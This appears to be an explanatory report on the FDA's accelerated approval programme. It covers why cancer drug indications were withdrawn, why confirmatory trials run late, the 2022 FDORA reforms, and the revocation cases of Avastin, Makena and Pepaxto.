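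Each of the four indications withdrawn in 2026 had been approved for about six years, well above the median. They were withdrawn for different reasons. Zepzelca's trial found no improvement in survival. When FDA approved Xpovio for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, an aggressive blood cancer, in June 2020, it required the sponsor, Karyopharm, to finish a randomised trial by December 2025 and submit a final report in April 2026. HealthTree's *FDA Withdraws Selinexor (Xpovio) Approval for People with DLBCL* reports that Karyopharm did not complete the trial.

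On 6 April 2026, in the month the report was due, Karyopharm asked FDA to remove the indication. FDA agreed on 30 April. In its letter, FDA (2026) also released the company from a separate trial of lower doses, whose report had been due in October 2023, because the withdrawal made both studies unnecessary. The timing suggests that a deadline can prompt a decision even when missing it has no automatic consequence. Patients had been able to get the drug for this use for almost six years without anyone establishing whether it helped them. Xpovio is still sold for multiple myeloma, a use that FDA had moved to full approval within 18 months.

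Tazverik's confirmatory trial found a higher rate of new blood cancers than FDA had estimated. FDA had approved the drug in 2020 for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, and for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. It already knew that some patients developed a new blood cancer during treatment, and put the rate at 1.7%. The trial compared Tazverik with a placebo, each added to two other drugs, in lymphoma patients. FDA (2026) reports that 18 of 318 patients on Tazverik, or 5.7%, developed a new blood cancer, and three of the 18 died. Nobody in the placebo group developed one. The trial's independent monitors recommended that all patients stop taking Tazverik immediately.

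Ipsen (2026), the company that sells Tazverik, announced on 9 March that it would withdraw the drug for both diseases. FDA published the formal notice on 22 June. This response was quick, but the evidence that prompted it took six years to emerge. Most of the patients who developed a new cancer had been taking the drug for one to three years. A short study designed to measure tumour shrinkage could easily underestimate such a risk, so a late confirmatory trial can leave patients exposed to unknown harms as well as an ineffective drug.

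### Which approvals end in withdrawal

The Harvard group also examined whether FDA could have foreseen the failures. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) compared 31 withdrawn cancer indications with 102 converted ones, using only what was known when FDA granted accelerated approval. They counted one more withdrawal than the group's earlier paper did, which makes no practical difference.

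Researchers scored each drug's original trial on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that accounts for a treatment's effectiveness, side effects and effect on quality of life. Of the 130 trials they could score, 86 showed low benefit and only 13 showed high benefit. Low-scoring drugs had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal after adjustment for other features of the trials. Combining the raw numbers from the group's two papers shows that 24 of the 86 low-scoring indications ended in withdrawal (28%), compared with five of the other 44 (11%).

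"Breakthrough" status and a genetic target were each also associated with about three-quarters lower odds of withdrawal. FDA gives breakthrough status to drugs whose early results suggest a large improvement over existing treatment, and it offers their makers closer guidance. Doctors give drugs with a genetic target only to patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 31 withdrawals to study. For a low score, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 14.3 times the odds of withdrawal.

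Tibau and colleagues conclude that for low-scoring drugs, FDA could reasonably ask for more evidence before approval, at least where other treatments or supportive care exist. Their results support more caution, but 72% of the low-scoring indications went on to full approval. A rule that excluded every such drug would have delayed about 62 successful approvals to prevent 24 failures. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much the 62 helped patients, which can't be judged from conversion to full approval alone.

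In the study, withdrawals were less common when the confirmatory trial was under way before approval, but this association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. Among indications that were withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the trial had begun before approval and 7.3 years when it had not.

Eight of the 31 withdrawals involved checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. The eight withdrawn uses belonged to four drugs (Keytruda, Opdivo, Tecentriq and Imfinzi), all of which stayed on sale for other cancers. Giving up one use costs a company much less than giving up a whole product, so the number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how willing companies are to remove a drug that has no other use.

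Withdrawals also became more common. Tibau and colleagues found that about a third of resolved approvals from 2013 to 2022 had ended in withdrawal, compared with 11% of those from 1992 to 2012. The gap is probably a little smaller than this, because they counted six withdrawals among the older approvals and FDA's dates indicate eight. But it is still large enough that the programme's long-run average may be a poor forecast for new cancer drugs.

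The reasons for withdrawal are harder to count. Tibau and colleagues attributed 12 withdrawals to a lack of benefit, nine to missing confirmatory data and ten to concerns about safety, efficacy or both, but these categories overlap. Other researchers examined 23 US withdrawals of drugs that the FDA had approved based on trials without a comparison group. In 16 cases, the drug had missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, and only two withdrawals were over safety.

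### A comparison with China

That second count comes from *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026). The paper compares the United States with China, whose conditional approvals resemble accelerated approval, and includes only drugs approved on the basis of single-arm trials, in which every patient receives the drug. By the end of August 2025, the United States had approved 161 cancer indications this way. Of these, 71 had converted (44%), 67 were open (42%) and 23 had been withdrawn (14%). China had approved 105, of which 25 had converted (24%), 78 were open (74%) and only two had been withdrawn (2%).

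China's withdrawal rate is low, but most of its approvals are too recent to have failed. Its regulator began granting them in large numbers only around 2020, and the first withdrawal came in 2024. Among resolved cases, the withdrawal rate was 7% in China and 24% in the United States, but the Chinese figure is based on only 27 approvals. Du and colleagues found that 27% of the open US approvals had passed their trial deadline, against 5% in China, where regulators usually allow three to five years and many deadlines have yet to arrive.

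China may also approve drugs that are less likely to fail, partly because it approves them later. For 38 indications that both China and the US had approved on single-arm trials, Chinese approval came three years later on average. Du and colleagues say that many companies apply in China only after a drug has succeeded elsewhere. Tumours responded in an average of 53% of patients in the Chinese trials, compared with 41% in the US trials. A regulator that approves drugs after others have tested them should have fewer failures, but its patients wait longer for drugs that work.

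Outcomes for those 38 shared indications were fairly similar. The United States had converted 12 and withdrawn four, while China had converted 11 and withdrawn one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chinese approvals may be harder to withdraw, however, because 67 of the 69 with published conditions did not specify what the confirmatory trial should measure. The FDA left this open for only about a quarter. A sponsor can more easily dispute that its trial has failed if nobody defined success in advance.

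The number of American approvals still open is also uncertain. In this study, Du and colleagues count 67 open approvals among single-arm approvals alone, roughly twice the number Tibau and colleagues gave a year earlier for all cancer approvals. Part of the gap is explained by the later study's inclusion of approvals granted after 2022, but researchers also differ in how they divide a drug's label into separate indications. Withdrawals are easier to agree on, and both groups' counts are close to the FDA's list.

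### What conversion proves

The FDA describes converted approvals as having "verified clinical benefit", but 34 of the 102 converted indications in the first study by Tibau and colleagues had an improvement in survival on the drug's label. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials had reported quality-of-life results, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

This agrees with the findings of Naci and colleagues and of Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* reports that confirmatory trials for diseases other than cancer also still rely heavily on surrogate measures.

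The other 68 converted indications may still help patients. A trial can miss a real gain in survival, and for some diseases a survival trial is no longer practical. BioCentury gives the example of Gleevec, which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. FDA granted full approval on evidence that the drug delayed progression of the disease. Nobody will run a randomised trial to test whether an effective drug for this leukaemia prolongs life, because too few patients would die during the trial and it would be unethical to deny the control group treatment. At least 11 of the 125 conversions on FDA's list are for this disease, and a strict survival test could wrongly count all of them as having no benefit.

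Tibau and colleagues also applied the European scale to the confirmatory trials, and the results were better than the survival count suggests. Of 98 scorable trials, 46 showed high benefit, 29 intermediate and 23 low. Before approval, only 12 of the same drugs' 101 scorable trials had shown high benefit. Confirmatory trials therefore often strengthen the case for a drug. But nearly a quarter of the scored conversions rested on evidence of low benefit, and these count the same as Gleevec's in an official total of conversions.

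The number of withdrawals also depends on what FDA requires for conversion. If FDA had required longer survival or better quality of life in every case, some of the 102 converted approvals would have been withdrawn or would still be open.

### Drugs that never enter the count

All these figures leave out drugs that went straight to regular approval on a surrogate endpoint. FDA decides from the start that the surrogate is good enough for these drugs, so they have no accelerated approval to convert or withdraw. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues, published in JAMA in July 2026, of 385 FDA approvals of drugs for solid tumours in adults between 2006 and 2025. A little over a quarter were accelerated approvals. Most were regular approvals, and most relied on surrogate endpoints.

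The evidence behind approvals also changed. The share of approvals based on trials whose main measure was survival fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 19% in 2021–2025. Over the same periods, the share based on trials that measured how many patients' tumours shrank rose from 10% to 43%, and the share supported by single-arm trials rose from 13% to 37%. Shkabari and colleagues object that regular approval on a surrogate measure "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials".

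FDA can still ask for further studies after a regular approval. But Maryam Mooghali and colleagues at Yale found that it often required no confirmatory study when it gave regular approval to drugs with breakthrough status, even if the main trials had used surrogate measures (reported by RAPS, 2024, the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists).

Some of these decisions are surely sound. A surrogate can be reliable in one disease and poor in another, and doctors considering a new use of a familiar drug already know much about its side effects. Shkabari and colleagues' figures do not show how many of the drugs failed to help patients, which is hard to find out without confirmatory trials. The figures do show that the withdrawal rate for accelerated approvals covers only a minority of the cancer drugs sold on incomplete evidence. FDA also faces an awkward choice, because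 accelerated approval requires a confirmatory trial that may fail publicly, while regular approval on the same kind of evidence does not.

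## Why confirmatory trials finish late

A late confirmatory trial delays withdrawal as well as conversion to full approval, because a drug that doesn't work stays on sale until a trial shows that it doesn't. When HHS OIG checked FDA's records in May 2022, 104 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of them (34%), covering 18 drugs, had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials more than five years late, and the longest delay was almost 12 years.

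A count of unfinished trials understates how often companies miss their deadlines, because it leaves out trials that finished late and includes recent approvals whose deadlines had not yet arrived. Anjali Deshmukh of Georgia State University and colleagues from Kesselheim's group looked at 177 trials attached to approvals from 2012 to July 2021, including those that had finished. RAPS reports that 54% missed their due date. The median trial finished about three and a half years after approval, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*.

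More recent delays look shorter. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements for accelerated approvals in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was 4.6 months. Seven requirements were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months.

Dardouri and DiStefano also estimated how many Americans would be eligible for each of these drugs. Their estimates range from about 334 people for a treatment for synovial sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, to between 33,700 and 36,500 for adagrasib, a lung cancer drug. The number who take each drug is probably much smaller, since many eligible patients receive another treatment or none.

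### Other studies that FDA requires

Companies owe FDA many studies unrelated to accelerated approval. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports a KFF Health News analysis that found hundreds of drug and medical device studies behind schedule. FDA can require a study to investigate a serious risk or to test a drug in children, for example. It calls these studies "requirements", and its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes them from "commitments", which companies agree to in writing but are not legally required to conduct.

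FDA concluded that most required studies are on schedule. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* that 1,147 of the 1,636 open requirements, or 70%, were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year. The other 489 were behind schedule, so FDA and KFF Health News can both be right.

The 70% also includes many studies that have barely had time to fall behind. Of the requirements that FDA set in 2024, 87% had not yet started. Those from 2018 better show what happens over time. By 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and 24% were delayed. RAPS describes other research that found companies had completed 76 of 88 post-approval trials by the end of 2023. However, FDA sets about 300 new requirements a year, so those 88 trials are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, and some of the completed trials may have finished late.

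Accelerated approvals probably make up a small part of this backlog, but their delays matter more than most because they leave doctors unsure whether the drug helps anyone. A late study in children, by comparison, leaves a gap in what doctors know about a drug that works in adults.

Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, shows how hard it can be to tell why a study is late. FDA gave it a regular approval in 2021 and required a long-term safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025, Hilzenrath reports, the study had enrolled only 21. By then FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug, one of the risks the study was meant to measure. Recruitment would be difficult for any company, because the diseases are rare and patients can get the drug without joining a study, but enrollment could also be this low because the company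 put little effort into recruiting.

### Why recruitment is difficult

Patients have less reason to join a trial once their own doctor can prescribe the drug. Most of the manufacturers whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed welcomed pressure to start confirmatory trials before approval, because it is easier to enroll patients then.

Standard treatment can also change during a trial. Suppose a company is comparing its drug with chemotherapy when another company's drug proves better than chemotherapy. Doctors will be reluctant to enrol patients who might receive the inferior treatment. The first company then has to change the comparison group, recruit where the better drug is unavailable, or start again. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag* lists advances in standard care and changes in a drug's ownership among the common challenges that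 HHS OIG identified.

FDA approved Clolar, a drug for childhood leukaemia, in 2004. The French company Sanofi bought the drug's maker, Genzyme, while the main confirmatory trial was still outstanding. That trial remained incomplete for nearly 18 years, according to NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track*, before FDA granted full approval in 2022.

These problems explain slow trials better than they explain trials that never start. In 2022, NPR found that 50 of the outstanding confirmatory trials (42%) had started more than a year after approval or had not started. Nineteen had still not started after at least three years, and four after more than ten. A few, such as trials of anthrax treatments, may be impossible to run in the usual way. For the rest, a company that expected recruitment to get harder after approval had good reason to start early, unless it lacked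 the money or was in no hurry for the results.

The first drugs to follow this route already had trials under way. In 1991 FDA approved the HIV drug didanosine while two further trials were running, and they confirmed its benefit in less than a year. With this example in mind, FDA wrote in its 1992 regulation that confirmatory studies would "usually be studies already underway", but it did not make this a condition of approval. Corrigan-Curay told NPR in 2022 that FDA would like every trial to be under way, but had to proceed if a drug met the standard and patients needed it. She added that only around 10% of accelerated approvals were still waiting for evidence after five years.

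### What a company gains by waiting

How much a company gains from a late result depends on how likely its drug is to succeed.

In this invented example, two companies each earn a profit of $200 million a year from a drug under accelerated approval. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the profit rises to only $210 million, because doctors already prescribe the drug widely. If it fails, the company withdraws the drug immediately and the profit falls to zero. Neither the result nor its timing changes when the patents expire, so a one-year delay replaces a year of sales after the result with a year of sales before it.

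| | Drug with a 90% chance of success | Drug with a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit that year if the result is on time | $189 million | $42 million |
| Profit that year if the result is a year late | $200 million | $200 million |
| Gain from delay | $11 million | $158 million |

Both companies gain from waiting, but the one with the weaker drug gains about 14 times as much. A year's delay is worth S − p(S + G), where S is the yearly profit before the result, G is the extra yearly profit from full approval and p is the chance of success. With these numbers, a company would need to be more than 95% confident of success to expect more profit from an early result than a late one. If full approval added $50 million a year instead of $10 million, the threshold would fall to 80%. A larger reward for confirmation would therefore give companies with good drugs a reason to finish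 trials sooner, but would have little effect on a company that expected to fail.

The calculation exaggerates the gain from delay in one respect. Gyawali and colleagues found that companies often keep selling a drug for some time after its trial fails, so reporting bad news does not end the income immediately. The calculation also leaves out the damage a delay might do to a company's reputation with FDA, on which its other products depend. But the incentive can matter even if a company does not plan a delay. The company may open fewer trial sites or assign its best staff to another project.

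The blood-pressure drug ProAmatine shows how much a company can earn before anyone confirms a benefit. FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in 1996 and gave its maker, Shire, four years to complete the confirmatory work. FDA found the trials inconclusive, but the drug remained on sale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated sales of nearly $238 million between 1996 and 2008. This doesn't prove that Shire deliberately delayed, since it ran at least one relevant study, which ended in 1999, but it had little reason to rush into another. Rachel Sherman, a former senior FDA official, told NPR that while a drug is on sale without a trial, "the company is very happy selling it", and the longer this continues, the less likely anyone is to establish the drug's benefit.

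### Trials that begin before approval

Tibau and colleagues compared conversion times among the 102 cancer indications that had converted to full approval. The median was 2.78 years for the 81 indications whose confirmatory trial had begun by the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years for the other 21. Including the indications that ended in withdrawal changed the medians only slightly, to 2.98 and 5.98 years.

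Drugs with weaker early evidence also took longer to convert. The median was 3.81 years for drugs whose original trial showed low benefit on the European scale and 2.37 years for the others. Drugs with a boxed warning, FDA's most prominent safety warning, took 4.61 years, compared with 2.90 for those without one. Drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival converted faster, in a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 for the rest.

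Companies may finish trials faster when they expect good results, but weak drugs also need longer trials. Tibau and colleagues' figures also give some support to the feasibility explanation. Drugs for rare diseases took a median of 3.40 years to convert, compared with 2.61 years for other drugs, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the researchers measured time from approval rather than from the deadline, a long wait in their data may reflect a long trial that finished on time.

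Part of the gap between 2.78 and 5.59 years arises because time is counted from approval, so the gap does not show that an early start would save a typical drug 2.8 years. If two trials each take five years, one that begins two years before approval will finish three years after it, while one that begins at approval or later will finish at least five years after it. Patients benefit from the earlier start because they spend less time taking an unconfirmed drug, but the trial itself is no faster.

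The two groups of drugs may also have differed from the beginning. A company is more likely to pay for a large trial before approval if it has plenty of money, a common disease to study and early results that make it confident. Each of these would speed up the trial even without the early start. Tibau and colleagues compared one feature at a time without adjusting for the others, so they could not separate these effects from that of starting early.

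With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the difference for drugs with low benefit is only moderately strong evidence. The difference for trials already under way is much less likely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect the kinds of drug and company involved. Given what manufacturers say about recruitment, starting early very probably helps trials finish on time, but it is unclear how much.

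### Aduhelm and the 2022 reforms

Congress changed the rules on confirmatory trials after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Its maker, Biogen, had tested it in two identically designed trials and stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The final data showed slower mental decline in only one of the trials. The FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no and one was uncertain.

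FDA then granted Aduhelm accelerated approval in June 2021. The drug clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are typical of Alzheimer's disease, and FDA decided that this effect was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee about accelerated approval, and its own statisticians opposed approving the drug at all. Three committee members resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

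People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues said that using accelerated approval this way, as a "salvage option" for a drug that cannot win full approval, is a bad sign for what follows. Medicare restricted coverage of Aduhelm to patients in certain clinical trials. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended its confirmatory trial, so that trial will not establish whether the drug worked. Plaque removal may still have been a sensible measure, since FDA has given full approval to two later drugs that also remove plaque. One of them, lecanemab, received full approval after passing a confirmatory trial.

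Two congressional committees investigated Aduhelm's approval and published a critical report in December 2022, the same month Congress passed FDORA. Aduhelm's confirmatory trial was not yet late, but the controversy drew attention to the whole programme as evidence of overdue trials was accumulating. HHS OIG had published its figures that September, and FDA had asked for more power to deal with late trials.

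Aduhelm also prompted the Inspector General's 2025 review of 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG chose ten of the drugs because people it interviewed were troubled by their approvals, and picked the other 14 at random. It had concerns about three of the 24: Aduhelm, the preterm-birth drug Makena, and Exondys 51 (eteplirsen), for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Because the sample deliberately included controversial drugs, three in 24 is probably higher than the rate for the programme as a whole.

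None of the three confirmatory trials finished on time. Aduhelm's trial never finished. Reviewers had worried before Makena's approval that its trial might not be feasible, and it ended in 2018, two years late, without showing a benefit. Exondys 51's trial was due in 2021 and was still unfinished when HHS OIG issued its report.

FDA's reviewers wanted to reject Exondys 51 in 2016. The drug is meant to restore dystrophin, a protein that patients' muscles lack, and key staff thought levels would have to reach at least 10% of normal to make a benefit likely. Patients in the trials reached less than 1%. The head of FDA's drug centre overruled the reviewers, partly because the company, Sarepta, might otherwise have been unable to pay for further research. Between 2019 and 2021 FDA approved three more drugs on similar evidence, and one reviewer felt bound by the earlier decisions. In November 2025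 Sarepta finally published trial results for two of its later drugs. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients on the drugs and patients on placebo was not statistically significant, but Sarepta still plans to seek full approval.

HHS OIG recommended that FDA define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that FDORA created to keep decisions consistent. FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when HHS OIG closed it in May 2026. FDA did adopt a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

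### What FDORA requires of confirmatory trials

Before FDORA, FDA could only encourage companies to start confirmatory trials early. Julia Beaver, then a senior official in FDA's cancer centre, told The Cancer Letter (2022) that a well-advanced trial at the time of approval was "the recommended advice we give companies" but not a regulatory requirement. FDORA lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or to begin within a set period afterwards. FDA must also specify the trial's conditions by the day of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and milestone dates.

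Companies now have to report progress on their confirmatory trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The reports give FDA earlier warning of trouble and more evidence if it wants to show that a company has not been diligent, but they cannot speed up recruitment.

FDA can choose whether to require an early start. Its *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes that a trial count as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company can show progress towards meeting it, and enrolment has begun. FDA "generally intends" to require this before approval, with exceptions only in limited circumstances, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). RAPS reports that under a separate draft from December 2024, FDA would not consider accelerated approval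 where an adequate confirmatory trial was infeasible.

The two drafts also make the old duty of "due diligence" more specific. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025) explains that FDA expects companies to give a trial enough resources, monitor its progress and change its design if it is falling behind. The guidance on trials under way was still a draft in May 2026, more than three years after FDORA, and even a final version would not bind FDA or companies the way a regulation does.

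FDA used its new power before the guidance came out. In March 2024 it turned down two applications from Regeneron for a lymphoma drug because the confirmatory trials were not far enough along. Conti (2025) discusses the case in *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*. Such refusals put pressure on a company before it has any sales to protect, which is when it feels the pressure most. They also make patients wait for a drug that may work, and they are hardest on small companies that need income from the drug to pay for the trial. In 2025, however, FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome and let the company wait until early 2026 to begin enrolment.

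### Whether trials have become faster

Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. Much of the later period came before FDORA, so the law cannot be the main reason. If the analysis grouped drugs by the date of their accelerated approval, the later average is also too low because it leaves out slower drugs still awaiting full approval.

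The worst delays seem to have become rarer, and some improvement in the rest is plausible. HHS OIG found 35 late applications in 2022, four of them at least five years late. Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 late requirements in January 2026, none of them that late, even though FDA had granted dozens more accelerated approvals in between. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one application can carry several requirements, and HHS OIG used the dates when trials were due to finish, while Dardouri and DiStefano used the dates when final reports were due. The counts can also miss delays when FDA replaces a failed or abandoned trial with a new one that has a later deadline.

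To judge FDORA, researchers would need to compare drugs that FDA has approved since the law took effect with earlier drugs at the same number of years after approval. The oldest of the new approvals are not yet four years old.

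## Revoking an approval when the company objects

Before FDA can revoke an accelerated approval, it must give the company a chance to defend the drug. According to FDA Law Blog, FDA has revoked three accelerated approvals: Avastin for breast cancer in 2011, Makena for preventing preterm birth in 2023, and Pepaxto for multiple myeloma in 2024. The first two cases followed the procedure in FDA's 1992 regulation, and the Pepaxto case followed the FDORA procedure that replaced it.

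### The original procedure

FDA is both a party to these cases and the judge. Its drug centre, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), argues for withdrawal, and the commissioner, who heads the agency, decides. Under the 1992 regulation a case went through four steps:

1. CDER sent the company a notice that proposed withdrawal, gave the reasons and offered a hearing.
2. The company had 15 days to request the hearing and 30 days to submit the data it wanted to rely on. If it missed the first deadline, it lost its right to a hearing.
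3. A presiding officer held a public hearing with a committee of outside advisers. CDER and the company presented their evidence and could question each other.
4. The commissioner made the final decision, which the company could challenge in court.

In practice, members of the public also spoke at the Makena hearing, the advisers voted, and the presiding officer wrote a recommendation, according to FDA's report on the hearing. Both sides could then respond to it in writing before the commissioner and the chief scientist ruled. The regulation set no deadline for holding the hearing or for deciding the case afterwards, but the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) goes a little too far in describing the old procedure as undefined apart from the right to a hearing.

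CDER needed to establish only one of several legal grounds. The most important is that the required trial failed to verify the drug's benefit. Others are that the company did not pursue the trial diligently, that other evidence demonstrates the drug is "not shown to be safe or effective", or that the company promoted it misleadingly. CDER did not have to prove that the drug was useless or harmful. The company could dispute the ground, for example by arguing that the trial had succeeded. It could also ask FDA to keep the drug on the market anyway, because under the law FDA "may" withdraw an approval in these circumstances but does not have to.

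The approval stays in force throughout the case under both the old and new procedures, so the company can keep selling the drug. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard, but no secretary did so in any of the three cases.

### What FDORA changed

FDORA replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting. CDER still has to notify the company and explain its reasons. The company can then appeal in writing and ask to meet the commissioner or an official the commissioner designates. That official must not have worked on the proposal and must not report to anyone who did. FDA also has to invite public comments and publish a summary of them with its response.

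The company can still ask for a meeting of outside advisers, but only if advisers have not already considered the issues. This limit could save a lot of time. In Makena's case, advisers met in 2019 to discuss the failed trial, and FDA had to convene them again for the hearing three years later.

The legal grounds are largely unchanged, and CDER still decides when to start a case. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the law calls the new procedure "expedited" but sets no time limit for any step.

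### Avastin and Makena under the old rules

| | Avastin (breast cancer) | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| Disappointing trial results reach FDA | November 2009 | March 2019 | May 2021 |
| Outside advisers first vote on removal or on the balance of benefit and risk | July 2010 (12–1 against the drug) | October 2019 (9–7 against) | September 2022 (14–2 against) |
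| CDER proposes withdrawal | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Hearing or appeal meeting | June 2011 | October 2022 | October 2023 |
| Approval ends | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| Time from results to proposal | 13 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| Time from proposal to removal | 11 months | 30 months | 7½ months |
| Total | 24 months | 49 months | 33½ months |

Avastin was already an established treatment for other cancers when FDA approved it for breast cancer. In the trial behind that approval, patients who took it with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel went about five and a half months longer before their cancer grew, but they did not live significantly longer. Genentech, Avastin's maker, then submitted two trials that combined it with other chemotherapy drugs. In those trials, Avastin delayed growth by only one to three months and again did not significantly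 extend survival. It also has serious side effects, including bleeding and high blood pressure.

Genentech's best argument was that Avastin might work better with paclitaxel, which neither of the new trials had tested in the same way as the first. It offered to run another trial with paclitaxel and asked to keep the approval in the meantime. All six advisers at the hearing opposed this, and the commissioner agreed. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) quotes the reply to Genentech: "This is not what Congress intended in establishing the accelerated approval program". If uncertainty were enough to keep a drug on the market, a failed trial would almost never lead to withdrawal, because a company can nearly always suggest another trial. The decision allowed exceptions in "unusual circumstances".

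Genentech's idea was still reasonable to test. A later trial, MERiDiAN, did combine Avastin with paclitaxel, and the typical delay in tumor growth was about two months. The first trial had therefore probably overestimated the benefit, and withdrawal did not deprive patients of the large effect Genentech had hoped to confirm. FDA was more patient with Zepzelca, whose first confirmatory trial also tested a different treatment from the approved one.

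Makena is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly to prevent early labour in women who had already had a preterm birth. In the original trial, 37% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The confirmatory trial was much larger, with about 1,700 women, and found almost no difference. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% on placebo, and the babies in the two groups were about equally healthy.

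Makena's owners argued that the second trial had enrolled the wrong women. Fewer than a quarter lived in the United States, and the participants were at much lower risk than those in the first trial, so the trial could have missed a benefit for high-risk women. This was a serious argument, and in 2019 seven of the 16 advisers voted against withdrawal. BioPharma Dive describes a drawn-out debate over whether the drug helped any particular group. Makena was also the only approved treatment for the problem. But FDA's analyses found no convincing benefit in higher-risk women, and at the end of the 2022 hearing 14 of 15 advisers favoured withdrawal.

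The delay prolonged women's exposure to possible harm, even though Makena was not especially dangerous. Fortune (2023) lists blood clots, depression and allergic reactions among its possible side effects, and FDA staff saw no reason for women to accept such risks without a confirmed benefit. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) quotes the commissioner, Robert Califf, calling it "tragic" that researchers had not yet found an effective treatment, particularly because preterm birth disproportionately affects Black women. That problem would have remained whether or not Makena was withdrawn.

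Shortly before the decision, the company asked FDA to delay the effective date of any withdrawal, but FDA refused. Its official notice, FDA (2023), ended the approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023. Some packs could still remain in circulation for a while because the commissioner left CDER to work out the next steps, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena Enforcement Discretion, Compounding Still In Limbo Post Long-Awaited Withdrawal*.

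### Pepaxto in the United States and Europe

FDA approved Pepaxto on 26 February 2021 for patients whose myeloma had resisted the main types of treatment. The cancer responded in 23.7% of the 97 patients whose results supported the approval, and the response typically lasted 4.2 months. Ten weeks after the approval, the Swedish company Oncopeptides sent FDA the first results of OCEAN, the confirmatory trial.

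The OCEAN trial randomly assigned 495 patients to Pepaxto or to an established drug, pomalidomide, each combined with a steroid. The typical patient went 6.9 months before the disease worsened on Pepaxto and 4.9 months on pomalidomide, though the difference was not statistically significant. Median survival was 19.7 months on Pepaxto and 25.0 months on pomalidomide. The estimated death rate was 10% higher on Pepaxto, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 44% higher. These results gave FDA good reason to worry that Pepaxto shortened lives, but did not prove it. Severe side effects were also more common on Pepaxto, affecting 90% of patients compared with 74% on pomalidomide.

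FDA issued a public safety alert in July 2021. On 22 October, six days before outside advisers were due to discuss the trial, Oncopeptides asked FDA to withdraw the approval and stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States. FDA cancelled the meeting. Twelve weeks later the company took back its request, which a sponsor can evidently do until FDA has acted on it. FDA then had to arrange a new meeting of the advisers, which took place almost 11 months after the original date.

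Oncopeptides' first argument was that OCEAN had succeeded. After seeing the results, the company reassessed 29 patients on pomalidomide whose disease seemed to have worsened but who had no test to confirm it. When it counted these patients as having got worse, Pepaxto's advantage became statistically significant (p = 0.03). FDA got almost the same answer when it applied the company's rules, but the advantage was not significant under FDA's own rules (p = 0.08). The advantage was at most two months by any of these methods.

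Oncopeptides' better argument was that the trial combined two groups of patients who responded differently. Patients who had never had a stem cell transplant appeared to do better on Pepaxto, including on survival, though the survival difference was not statistically significant. If the drug helped them and harmed others, the trial's overall average would be misleading. The company asked FDA to keep the approval for a narrower group.

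Peter Marks, who led FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, decided the appeal and upheld the withdrawal on two grounds: OCEAN had failed to confirm a benefit, and the evidence no longer showed Pepaxto to be safe or effective for its approved use. He considered the subgroup results useful only for suggesting a new trial, and said a request for a narrower approval belonged in a new application. He also noted that patients had several other treatments.

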